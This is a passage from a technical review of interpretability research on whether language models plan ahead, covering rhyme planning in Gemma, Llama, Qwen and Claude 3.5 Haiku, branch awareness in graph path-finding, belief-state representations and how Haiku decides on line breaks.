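In Gemma-3-27B, patching the cue word switches the rhyme in the early layers but stops working around layer 30. Patching the line break starts to work at about the same depth and peaks at 63% at layer 33 (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui call this a handoff and trace it to attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching any single head had no effect, but patching the path from the cue word through five heads to the line break switched the rhyme in 57% of samples, 90% of the peak from replacing the whole state. Patching random sets of heads never switched the rhyme. The evidence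 for the handoff is strong, but the percentages are rough because they come from only five prompt pairs.

Ma and Rui point out that patching might give the line break an influence it doesn't normally have. An experiment by Maar and colleagues on the same model makes this less likely. They blocked the model's attention to the cue word, the line break, or both. The model still rhymed well when only the cue word was blocked, so the line break's ordinary state must hold enough information about the rhyme. Blocking only the line break also did little harm, but blocking both ruined the rhymes, so either source is enough for the model to rhyme.

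Size alone doesn't determine which models use the line break. Maar and colleagues found that steering there had clear effects in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test, and in Gemma 3 27B. The effect is absent from Gemma 3 12B and from a 70B Llama model. No one has explained what the two models that show the effect have in common beyond belonging to the Gemma series.

### The carrot couplet in a small model

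Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Haiku also had "habit" available as an ending, but Gemma seems to have reached it differently.

Nainani and colleagues count a feature as planning only if it meets two conditions. First, it must promote a specific later word, as measured by the logit lens. Second, suppressing it early must change the next token and at least one token between that and the later word, and must remove the later word from the text. They checked the features behind each token leading up to "habit", and none met both conditions. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only when that word was due. At that point, features for sounds such as "et" combined with features for compulsion, as in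 "had to grab", so the model probably improvised the couplet.

This result comes from a single poem, and the method could have missed a plan. The features came from sparse dictionaries trained on the base version of the model, not the instruction-tuned one, and they covered only the outputs of the feed-forward layers. Still, a model can end a line with "habit" without any sign of "habit" in its earlier states.

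Jacopin's work on small models initially seemed to show the opposite. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with cross-layer transcoders, the type of dictionary that Anthropic had used. In one poem, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth breaks off after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for "-out" words and injected a feature for "around", one token position at a time. Intervening at the last position raised the probability of "around" to 0.457, while intervening at any earlier position left it near 0.00000005.

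The first version of the paper, in April 2026, presented this as a replication of Anthropic's planning site. But the model is about to write the rhyme at the last position in the prompt, whereas Anthropic's site is the line break, several words earlier. In a July revision, Jacopin corrected the claim and reported that the line break is inert in both models. One would expect improvisation to produce an effect right before the rhyme word.

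In a follow-up that September, Jacopin extended the tests to four models and six transcoders. In six of the seven combinations, the only effective position was again the end of the prompt, and in the seventh it was one token earlier. Features chosen at random also had their greatest effect on their own words at the end of the prompt. The location of the jump therefore mostly reflects where an injected feature has the shortest route to the output.

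The two position tests used different types of feature, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Jacopin selected features by the words they promote, so these features push the model to output a particular word. When the model had a whole line to write, injecting such a feature at the line break made its word the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Haiku's planned-word features represent the word itself.

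Jacopin therefore ran another test that doesn't depend on features, replacing the entire state at the line break, in every layer, with the state from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Together with Ma and Rui's results, this is fairly strong evidence that small open models don't rely on the line break when they rhyme.

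### How the conclusions fit together

The studies agree better about what models do than about what to call it:

| Study | Where the researchers intervened | Evidence required that the rhyme shapes the middle of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Cue word or line break, whichever worked best | The second line alone suggests the rhyme more often than chance |
| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | The steered line suits the new rhyme better than the original line does |
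| Ma and Rui | Cue word and line break, separately | None, since they measured only the ending |
| Nainani and colleagues | Positions with features that promote a later word | Suppressing one feature changes the next token, a token in between and the ending |
| Jacopin | Each token of the prompt in turn | None, since the tests measured only the target word or the rhyme |

The claim that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters relies on steering at the cue word. This steering affects models of every size because they can all attend to the word they have to rhyme with. Steering at the line break would support the claim for only a few of the models. The finding that planning is rare comes from stricter tests, which require either a specific future word or a line that clearly leads up to the new rhyme.

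A model could easily pass the looser test and fail the stricter ones. Suppose it keeps the sound "-ight" available and, near the end of the line, prefers "golden" to "wooden" because "-ight" words often follow "golden". The regeneration metric would detect this, but Nainani and colleagues' test would detect it only if some earlier feature promoted the specific word "light". Hanna and Ameisen's test might miss it if the steering was strong enough to produce a rhyme after "wooden" too. Nearly all the results from open models are consistent with this kind of late, local preparation.

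Hanna and Ameisen found traces of something similar in Qwen-3 14B, where a small minority of couplets involved features that promoted one particular word, such as "night", before the model wrote "in the night". They strengthened such features in the openings of children's stories. With the "night" feature strengthened, the model wrote that a girl saw a cat "in the night", where it had otherwise written that she saw a cat "and started to follow it". Only about 10% of outputs from the largest model contained the promoted word, adapted the words before it and stayed coherent. Hanna and Ameisen consider this an early form of planning for short phrases, though they are quite uncertain.

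### A rhyme family is not a set of candidates

The steering vectors that Maar and colleagues used probably represent the sound of a rhyme family rather than particular words, because each averages over many lines. Evidence from sparse dictionaries supports this reading for Gemma2 9B, where they found a feature in layer 20 that is active on words rhyming with "night". The feature is also active at the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not after the second line, when no further rhyme is due, so it behaves as if it represents the rhyme constraint. A corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on "-ight" words but not at the line break, which fits the failure of steering there. Steering Gemma2 9B with the difference between its "-ight" feature and one for "-eep" produced the intended rhyme in 832 of 1,000 samples, so a constraint is enough to change the ending.

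Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models represent the rhyme constraint "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final "d". Neither feature alone identifies the rhyme, since the vowel also fits "rain" and the consonant also fits "bed". This may be why the models produced the right vowel more often than a full rhyme.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, similar sound features at the end of the first line also activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". None of the five studies found this second step, from sounds to specific words, at the line break of an open model. Most of their methods could not have found it, because they manipulated whole rhyme families or whole hidden states.

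Maar and colleagues report one experiment on specific words in an appendix. They collected first lines that strongly suggested "night" or "light" as the rhyme and kept those after which the model chose the expected word at least 80% of the time, which left only a handful for each word. They then took the difference between the two groups' average states at the line break and used it to steer a couplet whose first line, "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", rhymes with both words.

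Steering changed the probability of a given ending by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than steering between rhyme families did. The small number of examples used to build the vectors may partly explain the weaker effect. But Maar and colleagues found elsewhere that the most capable models need only a few examples, or even a single pair, to be steered effectively between families. They suggest that planning for specific words may develop only as models get larger.

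Of the experiments in the five studies, this one is the most relevant to candidate continuations. "Night" and "light" rhyme, so their shared sound should largely cancel out of the vector. The remainder must distinguish the two words, though it could be a difference in subject, such as darkness and brightness. The result therefore suggests that Gemma3 27B can use more than a rhyme sound at the line break.

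Steering Gemma3 27B at the line break doesn't show that the model holds both "light" and "night" there. The researchers supplied the difference between the two words, and a vector that points from "light" to "night" can't change one word alone. Gemma3 27B is still the most promising open model for repeating Anthropic's measurement of "habit", because it uses the line break and responds to word-specific steering there.

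### The number of words a dictionary can show

Even if a model holds several words, the researcher's tools may not separate them. Jacopin used two transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, one with about 426,000 features and one with about 2.5 million. Jacopin reports that the smaller one separates rhyme groups, such as "-air" and "-out", but not words within a group, such as "chair" and "stair". The larger one has dedicated features for 209 individual rhyme words. The same hidden state might seem to contain one rhyme constraint or two candidate words, depending on the transcoder.

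In Jacopin's own lists, however, the smaller dictionary has separate features for 98 words, including one each for "found", "round", "around" and "ground". Jacopin sorted the words into 35 groups afterwards with a pronouncing dictionary, so the groups don't show that the features stand for sounds. The two dictionaries may differ mainly in which words they cover. If "chair" has a feature and "stair" doesn't, a state that holds both words will seem to hold only "chair".

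Incomplete feature coverage is a serious limit in either case. Jacopin searched all 2.5 million features for programming types such as "int" and "str" and found none, although a language model trained on code must represent them somehow. The absence of a feature for a word is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent that word.

A dictionary with more features doesn't guarantee a more accurate count. Dictionaries are trained to reconstruct the network's activity from a few features at a time, not to match the units that the network uses. A larger dictionary might reconstruct a single "-air" direction from features for "chair" and "stair", making one rhyme constraint look like two candidate words. Researchers could test for this by changing each feature separately in the original model and checking whether this affects only that feature's word. They could also compare dictionaries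 of several sizes on the same couplet to see how much the count depends on the dictionary. None of these studies reports such a comparison for words represented at a line break.

### Search, commitment and competing plans

Two of the five studies make claims about competing answers inside a model. Jacopin writes that both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B search for a rhyme but only Gemma commits to one. The proposed reason is that Llama's 16 layers are enough to find rhymes but not to keep one through to the output, whereas Gemma has 26 layers. The revised paper presents this depth limit as a hypothesis but still says that both models search.

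Some of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which shows rhyme words in the middle layers of both models. These words persist to the last layer in Gemma but fade before it in Llama. They may come from the sound alone, or they may echo the prompt, since one of Llama's prompts already contains "tree", "free" and "sea". The logit lens can't show whether the models are searching, which would mean generating alternatives and testing them in some way.

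Jacopin also cites an experiment in which injecting a feature for "that" into Llama raised the word's probability to 0.777. The experimenter chose "that" and injected its feature where the next word was due, so the result shows that the output can be pushed towards a word. It is not evidence that Llama already held "that" as a candidate.

The evidence for a commitment stage comes from an experiment in which Jacopin skipped layers in Gemma while it completed ten couplets. Gemma rhymed two of the ten with no layers skipped, none with layers 22 to 25 skipped, and eight with only layers 24 and 25 skipped. The drop from two to none could easily be chance, since both rhymes would fall in the group with no layers skipped about 24% of the time if skipping made no difference. The contrast between none and eight is much more convincing and suggests that layers 22 and 23 are important for rhyming. It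 doesn't show that these layers choose among alternatives. Jacopin didn't run the same test on Llama.

Another test was meant to show that Gemma can't reverse a commitment. Jacopin injected "around" from layer 22 onwards and then added "back" in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength. The probability of "around" rose slightly, from 0.457 to 0.509, and "back" stayed below 0.002%. However, Jacopin was still injecting "around" in those layers, and so was maintaining the commitment. Jacopin also notes that an attention head in layer 21 did not respond to "back", but it couldn't have, because layer 21 runs before layer 23, where "back" was first added.

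The proposed depth limit also fits poorly with Ma and Rui's results. When they replaced the states at the cue word in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the model ended the line with the new rhyme 59% of the time. A model of that size can evidently keep a rhyme through to the output fairly often. Differences in prompts or training may explain why Jacopin found Llama's rhymes unreliable.

Nainani and colleagues describe competing plans in a programming task that asks for the nth tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B writes the correct formula, but the base version writes 1 + 2(n − 1). In the base model, the researchers found some features that promote a later "2" and others that promote a later minus sign. When they suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula.

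This result bears more directly on whether a model holds several candidates at once than most of the work on rhyme does, because both features were active and removing one changed which formula appeared. But "2" occurs in both the wrong formula and the right one, so the two features don't clearly belong to competing answers. The base model may have represented only one formula, the wrong one, which contains both symbols, and may have represented the correct one only after the minus sign feature was removed.

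Some of the planning labels in this task are also doubtful. In the instruction-tuned model, Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for "2" back to the first layer at the word "find", in the request to find the nth tetrahedral number. The model processes text from left to right, so its state at "find" can't yet contain the word "tetrahedral", and a plan for the (n + 2) in the tetrahedral number formula could hardly have begun there.

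## Tasks in which the alternatives are known in advance

In an artificial task, the experimenter can list every valid continuation, including those the model did not choose, and look for each one in the hidden states. Researchers who study rhyme have to guess which alternatives a model might hold, because nobody can list every good second line for a couplet. If they look for "rabbit" and "habit" and find both, they may still have missed a third word.

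Artificial tasks also remove many of the associations that complicate the work on poetry. "Rabbit" may be active only because the prompt mentions a carrot, but node 17 of a graph has no such associations if the experimenter numbers the nodes at random. The drawback is that models may treat graphs differently from ordinary text.

### Two routes from node 1 to node 2

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models to find routes through graphs. The models had the architecture of GPT-3 Small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2020 model. Each prompt listed a graph's connections as pairs of numbers in random order, and the model had to write a route from node 1 to node 2.

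The paper's example has two correct answers, "1 11 8 2" and "1 17 13 2". The printed list of connections repeats two pairs and omits 1–11 and 17–13, which the answers need. With the missing pairs in place of the repeats, the graph contains three routes of equal length:

| Route | Where it ends |
|---|---|
| 1 – 11 – 8 – 2 | The goal |
| 1 – 17 – 13 – 2 | The goal |
| 1 – 23 – 7 – 9 | A dead end |

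The third route is a decoy. The routes share no intermediate nodes, and a few side branches, such as node 4 attached to node 17, add clutter.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues ask whether models are "branch-aware", meaning that a model maintains several plausible futures and compares them before it commits to one. They measure only whether information about the other futures is present. For example, if the model writes "1 11 8 2", they test whether the hidden states it computed while reading the prompt also contain information about "17 13".

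Those hidden states amount to about 590,000 numbers for a short graph, too many to analyze directly. The researchers therefore trained a network to compress them into one of 256 codes, from which a second network tries to rebuild the original states. Another network gave each path one of 512 codes. They then calculated the mutual information between the two codes. If X is the code for the hidden states and Y the code for a path, this is

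I(X; Y) = Σₓ Σ_y p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where p(x, y) is the share of prompts in which codes x and y occur together. Mutual information is zero if the codes are independent. It is one bit if knowing X always halves the number of equally likely values of Y.

For prompts that the model solved correctly, they divided the information about the unused correct path by the information about the decoy. They did this for models with standard next-token training and for models that also learned to predict the token after next:

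| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, short paths | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Two tokens ahead | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

Short paths have two intermediate nodes and long paths have four. Every ratio is above 1, so the codes share more information with the unused correct path than with the decoy.

Some of the drop in the ratio from 7.60 to 1.45 on long paths may come from a change in method. Long paths have too many possible combinations of nodes for the method used on shorter ones, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured the information about each node separately and took the average. The lower ratios therefore don't necessarily mean that models keep less of the alternative when the task is harder.

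### Why the ratio may not show a path in reserve

A ratio doesn't show how much information there is. A value of 7.60 could come from 0.76 bits against 0.10, or from 0.076 against 0.010. The codes are also too coarse to identify one specific path, let alone two. With 256 codes, a prompt's hidden states are reduced to at most 8 bits, while picking out one ordered pair from the 26 possible intermediate nodes takes log₂(26 × 25), or about 9.3 bits. The raw hidden states may well contain more. But the published ratio describes an average over many prompts, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show that the model held both routes in any particular forward pass.

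The choice of decoy causes a more basic problem. According to the paper's appendix, short graphs have two decoys and long graphs have one. Each decoy starts at node 1 and is as long as a correct route, but ends at a new node instead of the goal. The decoy and the unused path appear equally in the prompt, so a plain record of the input would not favour the unused path. They differ only in whether they reach the goal, which the model has to compute to solve the task.

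In the example, nodes 8 and 13 are both next to the goal, node 2. A model that has marked them as neighbours of node 2 has information about the unused path, whether or not it represents "17 13" as something it could write. Another of the paper's results fits this explanation. On short paths, the prompt's hidden states shared more information with the model's state when it wrote the second intermediate node, the one next to the goal, than when it wrote the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might. It would then find both 8 and 13 before settling on either route.

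*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes how a small network can solve such a task by computing, for every node at once, which other nodes can be reached from it, without singling out candidate routes. The researchers trained six-layer models on graphs with one-way connections and traced the computation behind individual answers. If a layer has recorded that 11 leads to 8 and that 8 leads to 2, the next layer can record that 11 leads to 2. Since each layer joins paths found by earlier layers, the distance covered can double with every layer. Such a network contains information about every route in the graph, including dead ends. Unlike ordinary language models, these models could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so the models in the branch-awareness study may have used another method.

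The ratio could be high even if the hidden states contained only the chosen path. Suppose a model always takes the correct route whose first intermediate node has the lower number, so in the example it goes through 11 rather than 17. Anyone who knows that it chose 11 can infer that the other correct route starts with a higher number, but learns almost nothing about the decoy. With 26 randomly assigned numbers, the chosen first node would share about 0.44 bits of information with the first node of the unused route and 0.058 bits with that of the decoy, a ratio of about 7.6. This matches the published figure only by coincidence, because the rule is invented and the study used coarse codes for whole paths.

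Whether this matters depends on how the models chose between two correct paths. If they chose by the order of the connections in the prompt, the chosen path would contain little information about the unused one. Researchers could check this by calculating the mutual information between the two paths. They could also add a path that reaches the goal but doesn't begin at node 1. If the hidden states had as much information about that path as about the unused correct one, the ratio would reflect closeness to the goal rather than whether a path is a possible answer.

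### Content, processing and guidance

Sion's *Before the Choice* (November 2026) deals with this kind of ambiguity directly. Its starting point is research on rats. In 2007, Johnson and Redish recorded cells in the hippocampus that represent places, and found that at a difficult junction their activity sometimes ran ahead of the animal, along one path and then the other. Sion asks what it would take to show something comparable in a language model, and separates three claims:

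- Content: the hidden states contain information about a possible future.
- Processing: the model constructs, updates or organises that information.
- Guidance: the information contributes causally to the choice.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. The branch-awareness ratios are evidence only about content, and they don't settle whether that content is a possible future or a map of the graph. Showing comparison in the full sense would require evidence of guidance and evidence that the model evaluated one future against another.

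Sion's experiments test only content. Each prompt describes a graph with two opening moves, A and B, which lead into separate branches with rewards at the end. The model answers with a single letter. Three of the models Sion tried, including Qwen3-32B, were only slightly better than chance at choosing between two-step branches. Google's Gemma-4-31B-it chose correctly in all 60 two-step graphs and in 48 of 60 four-step graphs, so Sion used that model for the experiments.

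Sion wanted to use Gemma's hidden state at the last token before the answer to decode part of the branch that Gemma did not choose. Sion first planned to decode the final node of that branch, but in all 300 pilot graphs this node had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could find it without following any path. Sion instead had the probe pick out the branch's second node from six candidates.

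The main test used pairs of graphs that differed in the unchosen branch but had the same best move. A pair counted as a success only if the probe was right about both graphs. Independent guesses would succeed in 1 of 36 pairs. Sion fixed the probe and the success criterion in advance and opened the test data only once.

The probe failed the criterion, which required it to beat four baselines. It beat only one, which scored zero. The probe succeeded in 2.0% of 293 pairs (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 3.8%), while a baseline that used seven features of the prompt and Gemma's answer, but none of Gemma's hidden states, succeeded in 19.5%.

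Further checks showed that the probe itself was a large part of the problem. It compared Gemma's hidden state with a fixed vector for each node's label, and it could not reliably detect even nodes that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen move. Simpler probes recovered other information from the hidden states. They predicted Gemma's choice with an accuracy of 0.97 or more at the best layers, and the gap between the two rewards with a score of about 0.93.

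Sion then replaced the fixed vectors with the hidden states that Gemma had computed while reading each label, and the direct probe's success rate rose to 0.688 in the best version. This does not establish that Gemma represented the branch it rejected, because each graph had only two nodes at the second step, one per branch. A control that identified the node on the chosen branch and then named the other one did better, at 0.818. Sion calls this reconstruction by elimination. A probe can seem to read the rejected branch from a state that contains information only about the chosen one, as in the invented rule about lower numbers.

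### Matched worlds

To rule out elimination, Sion redesigned the graphs so that the unchosen branch splits at its first node into P and Q. In one graph, P leads to a reward and Q leads to a dead end of equal length. In the matched graph, P and Q swap roles. The labels, the best move and the chosen branch are the same in both graphs, so knowing the chosen branch doesn't reveal whether P or Q leads to the reward.

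The order of the prompt also matters, because a hidden state depends only on the text up to its position. In the main condition, the lines that differ come after the mentions of P and Q that the probe uses, so Gemma's hidden states at those mentions are identical in the two graphs. Sion confirmed that they match bit for bit in 1,000 pairs. A decoder that had only these states and Gemma's answer would make the same guess for both graphs and be right about only one, for an accuracy of 0.5. Any higher accuracy would have to come from the state just before the answer.

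Sion also corrected the scoring. The original plan counted pairs in which both guesses were right and took 0.25 as the chance level. But a decoder with no information could still tend to give opposite answers for the two graphs, and would then get both right half the time. In a simulation of such a decoder, the original scoring showed an effect every time. Sion switched to accuracy on individual graphs, with 0.5 as the chance level.

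The first run was inconclusive because the probe identified the first node of the chosen branch only 40% of the time, and the plan required 80% on this basic check. With more data and a different layer, it reached 89%, and it also predicted how the chosen branch continued with 75.6% accuracy. For the unchosen branch, its accuracy was 52.1%, which is not reliably different from guessing (p = 0.18, based on 141 families of related graphs).

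Gemma may still have represented the unchosen continuation, despite the null result. The 95% interval, 0.480 to 0.557, includes a small effect. Sion estimated that a new test with about 600 families would have only a 35% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02, and decided not to run one. The probe also worked on the chosen branch, but Gemma might store the other branch in a form that the same kind of probe can't read.

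The information might also be at other token positions, since Sion examined only one and Gemma can still attend to the hidden states of the whole prompt when it produces its answer. When the lines that differed came before the mentions of P and Q, the probe's accuracy rose to 0.703. This result comes from exploratory data, but it suggests that Gemma encodes which way the unchosen branch continues, at least in some prompts. The best control without access to the state before the answer scored 0.186 lower, so that state seems to contribute something in combination with the others.

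In Gemma, the chosen branch may be easier for the probe to read than the rejected one. In 26 families where the labels' hidden states were identical for the chosen branch as well, the probe identified the correct continuation with 0.712 accuracy. Sion treats this difference as a hypothesis for a new study, because the subset is small, was selected after the fact and did not have the same prompt order.

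These results don't directly contradict the branch-awareness study, because the unused path there was as good as the one the model wrote, while the rejected branch in Sion's graphs had a lower reward. Once a model has compared the two rewards, it may need only the difference and could discard the losing route. The strong reading for the reward gap would fit this, although the experiment didn't test whether Gemma used that information to choose. Failure to find the losing path before the answer is therefore not evidence that the model didn't compare the two branches.

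A model may also not work out where a branch leads until it has taken a step along it. In *Efficient and Trainable Language Model Test-Time Scaling via Local Branch Routing* (2026), a language model processes each permitted next digit of a graph problem before a separate router picks one. A probe for the target node did worse on the hidden state before the branch than on the state after the correct digit. Part of this difference is expected, since the correct digit is itself a clue to the target. But states after correct and incorrect digits also differed clearly, and the router could use this difference to choose. The method compares the candidates explicitly, but it does so outside the language model's ordinary forward pass and only after the model has received each candidate as input.

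### Weighing futures without listing them

A model can also account for many possible continuations without representing any of them, by tracking the situation that is producing the text. Each possible situation implies its own probabilities for what comes next.

A simple example is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and repeats these three stages forever. An observer sees only the digits and has to infer the stage. The process is a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states (called stages here to avoid confusion with the network's hidden states) and emits a token at each step. The observer's probabilities for the stages, given the digits so far, are called a belief state.

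Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each stage and sees a 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely an explanation as the random digit, because the random digit is a 1 only half the time. The observer should therefore believe with probability 2/3 that the random digit comes next, and with probability 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. This gives the following probabilities for the next two digits:

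| Next two digits | If the random digit is next (2/3) | If the fixed 0 is next (1/3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The observer has stored only the probabilities of the three stages, but these determine the probability of every future string, including all 1,024 strings of ten digits. In general, let η be the row of stage probabilities, and let T(x) be a table of the probabilities that the process emits token x while moving from one stage to another. After token x, the new belief state is

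η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The probability of a future string x₁x₂…xₙ is η T(x₁) T(x₂) … T(xₙ) **1**. An observer can calculate it when needed without keeping a list of strings.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for belief states in small transformers trained on sequences from such processes. They fitted a linear map from the network's hidden states to the correct stage probabilities. For a process with three stages, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. The same fractal appeared when they mapped the network's 64-dimensional hidden states onto the triangle. It disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input, so the map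 doesn't produce the fractal from just any data.

The three-stage process is a limited test of whether the networks represent more than the next token, because its belief states largely match its next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues therefore used another process, in which a third digit depends on two random ones. Many of its belief states imply the same next token but different later tokens. Distances between pairs of belief states in the network closely matched the theoretical distances (R² = 0.95), but matched the distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). The researchers could find the belief states only by combining the hidden states of all layers. Because the distinctions between these states matter only for later tokens, the networks may keep them through pre-caching.

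In this picture, the network holds several possibilities at once, but they are possible stages of the process, not candidate continuations. The network doesn't need a separate representation of "the next two digits are 10". An experimenter also can't remove one stage and see whether the others stay the same, as in the test for "rabbit" and "habit", because the stages' probabilities must add up to one and lowering one raises others. Updating a belief state weighs the stages against one another by how well they explain the text already seen, and doesn't evaluate how well a possible continuation would turn out.

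Shai and colleagues showed that the belief states were present but not that the networks used them, and their processes had only three to five stages. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) later extended the three-stage experiment to study model scale. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, by Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), is more relevant to ordinary language models. The researchers gave six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 processes. Most of these processes were new, so the models had to learn their rules from the prompt.

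At the best layer, linear probes recovered the belief states with R² values of 0.83 to 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the probes did clearly better than the next-token probabilities alone would allow. Balcells and colleagues then changed the part of the hidden states that encodes the belief state, usually at the last ten letters. The models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief state, and random belief states did not have this effect.

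This is causal evidence that language models use something close to a belief state to predict the next token. It's less clear whether they use it to prepare for later tokens. The next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so changing one usually changes the other. Balcells and colleagues also tried changes to the belief state that didn't change the next-token probabilities, and could still read the effects of those changes in later layers. But they leave open whether this information affects anything the model predicts at later positions. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a study of interacting agents, cautions, citing earlier research, that models can pass the usual tests for a world model and still hold an incoherent state.

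Belief states could become very large in realistic settings, where many things are uncertain at once. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained networks on five processes running in parallel, with each token encoding the output of all five. Each process needed three dimensions, so tracking every combination would take 3⁵ = 243 dimensions, or 242 once the total is fixed. Tracking the five beliefs separately takes only ten, because fixing the total for each process leaves two dimensions. The networks used about ten, and they placed the five beliefs in perpendicular parts of the hidden state.

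Separate beliefs about each process lose no information if the processes are independent given the tokens seen so far. Otherwise they lose the connections between the processes, much as separate probes for each position lose the pairing of "New" with "York". When the researchers made the processes depend on one another, the networks still learned separate beliefs first, even though this made their predictions worse. They only gradually added dimensions to represent the connections.

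## How one candidate wins over the others

A network that tracks belief states can keep several possibilities open indefinitely, but a language model writing text must choose one word at every step. Researchers have traced how models make this choice in several kinds of task, most of which involve the next word or an intermediate answer. These choices are easier to follow than the choice of a rhyme word because each candidate has a logit that researchers can track through the layers. For the same reason, the results may not apply to a word that is still eight tokens away.

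On the five grades, which run from holding only a constraint to evaluating each candidate, the cases fall as follows:

| What the model has to settle | Highest grade with good evidence |
|---|---|
| Whether the next word fits on the line | Evaluation, but of a single word |
| Which city to list next | Output competition, after excluding cities already listed |
| Which tokens rank first, second and third | Output competition, as in every language model |
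| Which of several permitted answers to give | Output competition |
| Which reading of an ambiguous sentence to continue | Output competition between two constraints |
| Which intermediate answer to use in a two-step question | Co-activation, and only from correlations |
| Whether to answer a question or decline | Inhibition in one direction |
| Which diagnosis to follow up | Output competition |

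The decision to break a line is the clearest known example of a comparison inside a language model, so this section uses it as the standard for the other cases.

### A word's length against the space left on the line

Emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum line width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line ends, although its tokens don't come with character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

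In the main example, a line can have up to 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". The word needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight are left, so Haiku predicts a line break with a probability of 0.79.

The network first has to work out how much space is left, which means comparing the number of characters so far with the width of earlier lines. It stores both numbers as points on curves. The average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. An attention head then lines up one curve with the other. How strongly a head attends to an earlier position depends on the dot product of two vectors, one computed from the current position and one from the earlier position. In a simplified version with circles instead of twisting curves, a count c sits at angle θc and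 a width k at angle θk. If the head's weights rotate one circle by θε, the dot product is

cos(θ(k − c − ε)),

which is highest when exactly ε characters are left. The head therefore attends to the previous line break as the current line fills up. Points along a straight line would not work, because multiplying two positions on a line gives a number that just keeps growing. Several heads use different offsets. One of them alone would produce much the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, but together they give a precise estimate.

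About 90% of the way through the network, the hidden state contains both the space left and the length of the next word, in nearly perpendicular directions. This makes the two easy to compare. Suppose the state contains ru + ℓv, where r is the number of characters left, ℓ is the length of the next word, and u and v are perpendicular vectors of length one. Its dot product with v − u is

(ru + ℓv) · (v − u) = ℓ − r,

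and the word is too long whenever the result is positive. For "aluminum" it is 10 − 8 = 2. If both numbers lay along the same direction, the state would contain only their sum, 18, which would be the same for an eight-character word with ten characters left.

The real directions curve slightly, but a flat boundary still separates words that fit on the line from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues used this boundary to predict line breaks in real text. A random position with a line break scored higher than a random position without a break 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's wrong predictions of the next word.

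In the attribution graph for "aluminum", the most influential feature activates when the next word would overrun the line. It raises the logit of the line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two main inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching boundary. Other features lower the logit of the line break when the next word barely fits.

The researchers then took the part of the hidden state that encodes the remaining space and replaced it with its average value for other amounts of space. The prediction of a line break changed accordingly, although they had not changed the representation of the word. Some of the heads that count characters also attend to "@@", a marker in lists of code changes. The researchers used this part of their account to cause an error. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text, it disrupted the prediction of a line break,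 even though the line's length stayed the same.

There is strong evidence that Haiku compares the two quantities. It represents them separately, a later feature depends on how they relate, and changing only one of them changes the outcome in the expected direction. No other study in this section shows all three. The comparison counts as evaluation because Haiku computes whether a candidate would work and acts on the result.

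However, Haiku compares a word with the space left on the line, not with another word. A more thorough network might check every plausible word and move the probability of those that are too long to the line break. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this by comparing Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks. The two differed considerably, so Haiku doesn't seem to work this way. They didn't study what happens when several plausible words differ in length. Some line-break features lower the logits of long words in general, which could help "tin" against "aluminum" near the end of a line. But each word's logit would then change according to its own length, without the two words being compared.

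The comparison also affects when Haiku writes "aluminum" more than whether it does, since the word can open the next line. It covers only the next word. A similar demonstration for couplets would need a quantity in the hidden state that measures how well a line could lead up to "habit", and nobody has identified one. Word length is much easier to look for because researchers can count the characters themselves.

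### Ruling out the answers already given

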